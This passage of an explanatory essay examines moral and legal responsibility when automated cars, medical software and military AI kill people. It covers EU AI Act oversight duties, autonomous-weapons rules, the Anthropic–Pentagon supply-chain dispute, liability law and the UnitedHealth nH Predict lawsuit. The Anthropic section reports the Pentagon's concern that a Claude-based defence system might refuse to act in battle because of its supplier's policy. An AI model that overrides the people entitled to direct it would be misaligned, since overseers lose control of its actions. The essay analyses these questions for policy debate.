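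They would also improve moral accountability without making every calculation understandable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think technical explanations are neither enough nor always necessary. A doctor who understood the program's record and limits could tell a family why she relied on it, even if she could not explain why it chose that exact dose.

For public accountability, the tracing condition requires officials, not just contractors, to understand and explain the system. Officials who understand it can still withhold what they know. More control over Maven would not have made the Pentagon release its report on the Minab strike, though a legal duty to publish might have.

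The gap in active responsibility may be the hardest to close. Training can give people knowledge and skills, but they also need the motivation to use them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to aviation, which took years to build a culture of safety. An organisation can formally meet the tracing condition by naming a well-trained doctor as responsible. But experiments in which trained doctors followed an AI's errors suggest that the organisation should measure whether that doctor catches mistakes.

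Another difficulty with the tracking condition is deciding whose reasons count. Uber's engineers had delayed the car's braking to avoid false alarms, so the car tracked the company's wishes but did not adequately track a pedestrian's interest in staying alive. A system can therefore be under human control and still be dangerous if it tracks the wrong people's reasons.

### Whom the public blames

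In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. People disliked it even when the decision turned out well. Limiting the machine to giving advice showed some promise in reducing this aversion, but eliminating it was difficult.

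Polls show similar reluctance about self-driving cars. In a survey by the motoring organisation AAA in early 2025, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. The survey measured acceptance, so it does not show whom people would blame after a crash or how safe the cars are.

In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues gave participants descriptions of crashes in which a car had killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of it. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues warned that the public might therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that leaving juries to set the standards might not make the cars safe.

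Public blame does not prove moral responsibility, because a majority can blame someone out of prejudice or ignorance. Survey participants judge a short description, which may leave out what the driver could see or what the manufacturer knew. Most people also know much more about driving than about designing software, so they may recognise a driver's mistake more easily.

Public opinion is still relevant to some theories of responsibility. Habli and colleagues note that many philosophers regard blame as a social practice of expressing resentment when people fall short of what others expect of them. On that view, surveys can help show what people expect of a doctor or a car company, but not whether a particular doctor met those expectations or whether the expectations were fair.

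The results of Awad and colleagues fit two explanations. Participants may have made the human driver a moral crumple zone for the machine's mistake. Or they may have reasoned that a person can understand the danger and a machine cannot. In that case, it is sensible to blame the machine less, provided its makers do not escape blame as well. To decide who was to blame for a real crash, an investigator would have to find out what the driver and the makers each knew and could have done.

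## What the law requires before and after a death

The law can require precautions before anyone is hurt, and it can make someone pay compensation for a death even if nobody is to blame. Both kinds of rules apply to cars and medical software. The rules for weapons are much weaker, and the families of people whom weapons kill by mistake can rarely claim compensation in court.

### Human oversight in the EU

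The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, contains the best-known legal duty to keep people in charge of machines. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that this duty is still in the Act after this year's amendments.

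Article 14 generally doesn't require a human to approve each of a system's decisions. But when a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article also sets no minimum number of system mistakes that an overseer must catch.

The Act's high-risk category includes software that ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients, and AI in many medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and cars are regulated mainly under separate vehicle-approval rules.

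None of these oversight duties apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them days before they were due to start. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, which include emergency triage. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

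A system on the market before the date the Act sets for it falls under the Act only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards, though separate rules cover systems for public authorities. A private hospital that buys a triage program in mid-2027 could therefore use it for years without the program having to meet Article 14.

### Safety cases, recorders and incident reports

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. After a death, investigators can use a safety case to establish what the maker knew and assumed beforehand, which helps them distinguish negligence from an unforeseeable accident. An honest safety case for Uber's test car would have had to explain how the car handled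 people crossing away from a crosswalk.

But a company can write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the plane's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the plane was safe.

Event recorders preserve the last moments before a crash and can show whether the driver braked or steered. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending the pre-crash recording in ordinary US cars from five seconds to 20. The software in the Tempe car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so a five-second record would have missed the beginning of the failure. Standard recorders store speed and braking but not how software classified an object, which the Tempe investigators learned from Uber's own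 logs. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs automatically.

A recording is useful only to people who can obtain it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the family's lawyers wanted data from the car's computer, but Tesla said it could not find the data. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that an expert working for the family then recovered it.

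Incident reports let investigators see that accidents in different places have the same cause. The hospitals using the Therac-25 couldn't see this. In 1990, Congress passed the first federal law requiring US hospitals to report deaths from medical devices. NHTSA now requires companies to report serious crashes involving self-driving or driver-assistance systems within five days, but it doesn't require mileage figures, so crash rates can't be calculated from these reports. Article 73 of the AI Act will generally require makers of high-risk systems to report a death within ten days, although most medical devices have their own reporting rules.

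### Rules for autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. The directive does require realistic testing, and senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive those reviews in an emergency.

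The rule may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive to reflect AI's growing abilities, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the military had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new text foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor it, which would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, but gives no guidance on solving them. The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and its AI does not choose or strike targets by itself, but the directive would allow it to change that practice.

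Some in Congress want a firmer rule. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. Congress was still working on the bill in early December. Any such rule also needs to define clearly what it covers, and Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

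Military officials do not always follow the guidance they have. In October the GAO, Congress's auditors, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent all of the Pentagon's AI work, and some were at an early stage. The principles are only a memo, so officials who ignore them break no binding rule.

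No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. At UN-backed talks in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, countries agreed to keep working on possible rules until 2028 but did not commit to making them binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The talks work by consensus, so any of the 128 member countries can block a decision.

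The US and Russian delegations had already weakened the draft before the final meeting, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. They secured the removal of a requirement that a human verify any target chosen by AI before a strike, and of requirements that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably". The Red Cross wants a rule that life-and-death decisions "are never handed over to machines", WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. The general laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, but they do not specify whether a person must make that distinction.

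### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Where the law doesn't require human approval, a company can try to require it by contract. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models on condition that nobody used them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

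*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts what Anthropic and the Pentagon told each other. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department.

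Each side has a serious argument. Anthropic can argue that a maker may know better than its customer how a product fails, and that a legal use can still be unsafe. Neither American policy nor any treaty requires a person to approve each strike, so "all lawful uses" could include fully autonomous strikes. The Pentagon can reply that voters chose the government, not Anthropic, and that an army can't depend on a system that may refuse an order in battle because of its supplier's policy.

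In late February and early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

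The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a company does, not why. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries,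 not to cover an American company that was open about its safety restrictions.

The courts also emphasised different facts. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic could train restrictions into a model. Both can be true, because training happens before the customer receives the model.

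On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to any government contractor. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

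Neither ruling settles whether any AI is reliable enough to choose whom to kill. But the dispute shows that a customer can avoid contractual safety limits by finding a supplier who doesn't insist on them.

### One crash under five kinds of law

Suppose a driver switches on her car's driver-assistance system at night and looks down at her phone. The software misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, and the car kills him. The maker knew from tests that the system often missed people in dark clothes, but it let drivers use the system after dark and told them in the manual to watch the road. A court would value the family's loss at $3 million.

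| Kind of law | Who pays | What someone must prove | Incentive it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The driver, the maker or both | That the person or company was careless and this caused the death | Take the precautions a court would expect |
| Product liability | The maker | That the car was defective and the defect caused the death | Fix dangerous designs and give clear warnings |
| Strict liability for the vehicle | Whoever the law names, such as the car's owner | That the car caused the death | Prevent crashes whenever that costs less than paying for them |
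| No-fault compensation | A public fund or an insurer | That the man died in a road accident | Weak, unless those who cause more crashes pay more into the fund |
| Criminal law | Usually nobody pays the family, though a court may order it | A crime such as negligent homicide, beyond reasonable doubt | Avoid conduct that could lead to prison |

Under negligence, a jury might put 60% of the fault on the driver and 40% on the maker. In places where each owes only their own share, the driver would owe $1.8 million and the maker $1.2 million. If the driver had $50,000 of insurance and no savings, the family would receive $1.25 million, less than half its loss.

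Dividing the fault can also weaken the maker's reason to improve the car. Suppose a $20 million software change would prevent ten deaths like this one. The deaths would cost families $30 million, so the change is worth making. But a maker that expects to pay only 40% of each loss would save just $12 million, so making the change would lose it $8 million. If it had to pay in full, it would save $10 million after paying for the change.

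Now suppose the maker tested the car carefully, the driver was watching, and nobody could have foreseen the mistake. The family would get nothing under negligence law. Product liability might not help either, because American courts often require proof that a safer design was practical. Strict liability would still make someone pay. Germany, for example, makes a car's registered keeper pay for deaths the car causes, up to a limit, without proof of fault. New Zealand's public accident scheme would also pay, but it generally prevents families from suing for compensation. Without a lawsuit, the maker might never have to hand over its test results, so a country with such a scheme needs investigators who can demand them.

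Making companies pay for every death could slow down safer technology. Suppose self-driving cars would reduce a region's road deaths from 100 to 20. Their maker would owe $60 million for the 20 deaths and receive no credit for the 80 people saved. If the human drivers who would have caused the 100 deaths had only $50,000 of insurance each, they would have paid $5 million in total. The safer cars would look far more expensive, mostly because the law lets human drivers leave victims' families with the loss. Requiring drivers to carry more insurance would reduce that distortion while keeping the company liable.

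### A driver in prison or a company in court

*Benavides v. Tesla* closely resembles the imagined crash. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida in April 2019 with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend.

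In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation for Tesla's share of an implied total loss of about $130 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, almost five times the compensation. Florida and two other states want the appeals court to cancel the award or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that limit were based on Tesla's share alone, the total would fall from $243 million to about $172 million.

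The appeal is still under way. In November Tesla argued that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims reply that Tesla misled the driver about how safe Autopilot was and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A driver's recklessness does not rule out a defect, because if a maker can foresee that some drivers will stop watching, a design that lets them do so can also be a cause of the crash.

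Outside groups disagree about the incentives. Kang's *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (2026) reports that business groups say the verdict could stifle new products. Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers says such awards encourage safer ones. Both groups have money at stake. A maker that pays only a third of the loss has a weak incentive to prevent it. Punitive damages can make up for that, but juries set them after the fact, so a company can't easily weigh them against the cost of a safer design.

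After the Tempe crash, prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with some of the victim's family. The car's operator was the only person convicted. She was charged with negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Both cases involved a driver who was not watching the road. The civil jury in Florida could assign most of the responsibility to the driver and still hold the company liable for the rest. A prosecutor has to prove every element of a crime against each defendant, which is much easier to do against a driver filmed watching a television show than against a company whose engineers, managers and executives each made part of a bad decision.

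### New rules in Europe and Britain

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier to sue the maker of a product, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Member countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A maker can't avoid liability by showing that a fault came from an update it controlled or from its failure to supply a safety update. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, so a maker can't defend itself just by saying that the machine taught itself, as in Matthias's argument about the Mars rover.

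A family still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the family presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes that point excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that it is likely. The maker can try to disprove these presumptions.

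In the imagined crash, a maker found liable under the directive would owe the family the whole $3 million even though the driver was also at fault. The maker could then try to recover part of it from the driver. Liability for the whole sum protects the family from the driver's lack of insurance and gives the maker a reason to make the $20 million change. But a maker can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

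Under the directive, a court presumes a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The delay to the AI Act also means that families bringing these claims cannot use a breach of its Article 14 to trigger this presumption until that article applies.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise each type of self-driving car, and a named company must take responsibility for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, such as going through a red light. They must still take over when the car alerts them to do so and gives them enough time. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays the victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

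The safety standard is a "careful and competent" human driver, which is higher than the average driver used for comparison in most robotaxi statistics. A company commits a crime if it hides or misstates important safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies as a result. Official inspectors will investigate accidents to prevent future ones, without assigning blame. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

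The Act would not protect the driver in the imagined crash, because her car only assisted her. Buyers therefore need to understand which kind of car they have. Even in a car that drives itself, the law could still create a moral crumple zone if "enough time" meant a few seconds for someone who had been reading.

### Deaths by mistake in war

Criminal law seldom applies to accidental killings in war. Under the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, war crimes generally require intent and knowledge, so an officer who mistakes a school for a barracks is not guilty of deliberately attacking civilians. Some international tribunals have accepted recklessness as enough, so it matters that UN investigators thought the Minab strike "went beyond negligence". But neither the United States nor Iran is a member of the International Criminal Court.

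In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, by mistake and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime. It reasoned that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had known the building was a hospital. It offered families about $6,000 for each death.

Victims' families can rarely sue either. Relatives of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed the case because American law bars claims arising from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for 248 Iranian victims, about $250,000 each, without admitting legal liability.

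In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposes requiring states to compensate civilians they harm in war, whether or not the attack was lawful. Prosecutors could still charge people with war crimes. A family in Minab would only have to show that American missiles killed their child, not who approved the target, how Maven ranked it or whether anyone was reckless. Crootof also expects the cost of compensation to encourage states to prevent such deaths.

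How well that works depends on the amount paid per death. At the Kunduz rate, payments for the 157 deaths the UN counted in Minab would total less than $1 million, which is less than the cost of one Tomahawk missile. At the rate for Flight 655, they would total about $39 million. That is probably more than a team of ten people working to protect civilians costs in a year, but still a small part of the cost of a war.

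One objection is that a rich state could treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. A state that has to pay for every death it acknowledges also has a reason not to look for victims, so someone independent would have to count them. An army that hides among civilians could make its enemy pay for deaths it had made likely, unless the rules divided the cost between them. The biggest obstacle is probably political, because the states that would pay most are among those that have just refused binding rules on autonomous weapons. A country could help families without waiting for a treaty by paying fixed amounts for the deaths it causes.

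### Does a required reviewer make anyone safer?

Many of these rules depend on a person who can overrule the machine. A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth illustrates how little difference that power can make. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, by a critic of the industry, describes the case. A program called nH Predict estimates how many days of care patients will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million others. Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

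According to the complaint, about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The 90% figure is not the program's error rate, because it doesn't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal, but many others may have been too ill to try.

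Internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimate, and employees who missed it risked discipline. An employee in that position may have the authority to disagree with the program but has a strong reason not to. In a separate lawsuit, patients allege that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, used a different system to reject claims in batches, at about one a second.

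UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions. If a court accepts that, more of the responsibility for the denials falls on the employees who made them, whatever pressure they were under. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2026) reports that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states, but by September no judge had allowed it to proceed on behalf of them all. In 2025 a judge let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth broke its promises about how it would make decisions. In March 2026 another judge ordered the company to disclose how the program was built and whether it was meant to replace doctors.

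A reviewer can protect a company more than the public. Suppose a diagnostic program's mistakes would kill ten patients, the damages for each death are $3 million, and a required reviewer catches one mistake. If the supplier owed the full loss, its bill would fall from $30 million to $27 million. If courts put 60% of the blame on the reviewer, the supplier would pay only $10.8 million. The reviewer would have prevented a tenth of the deaths but cut the supplier's bill by almost two thirds. An employer usually has to pay for its own employees' negligence, so a company benefits most when the reviewer is a customer, such as a driver, or works for someone else, such as a hospital doctor.

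Ben Green reached a similar conclusion about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining 41 such policies, Green argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look acceptable. Green would require agencies to show that human oversight works before relying on it.

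Given the experiments on automation bias, that is a better rule than requiring only a signature. It still leaves room for reviewers, who can add safety if they have enough time, independent information and freedom to disagree. Article 14 covers a reviewer's power to override a machine better than it covers the time needed to use that power. Lawmakers could also require organisations to measure how many planted errors their reviewers catch, and keep the supplier liable for defects that a reviewer misses. After a death, these measurements would help a court judge whether the reviewer was careless or never had a realistic chance of catching the mistake.
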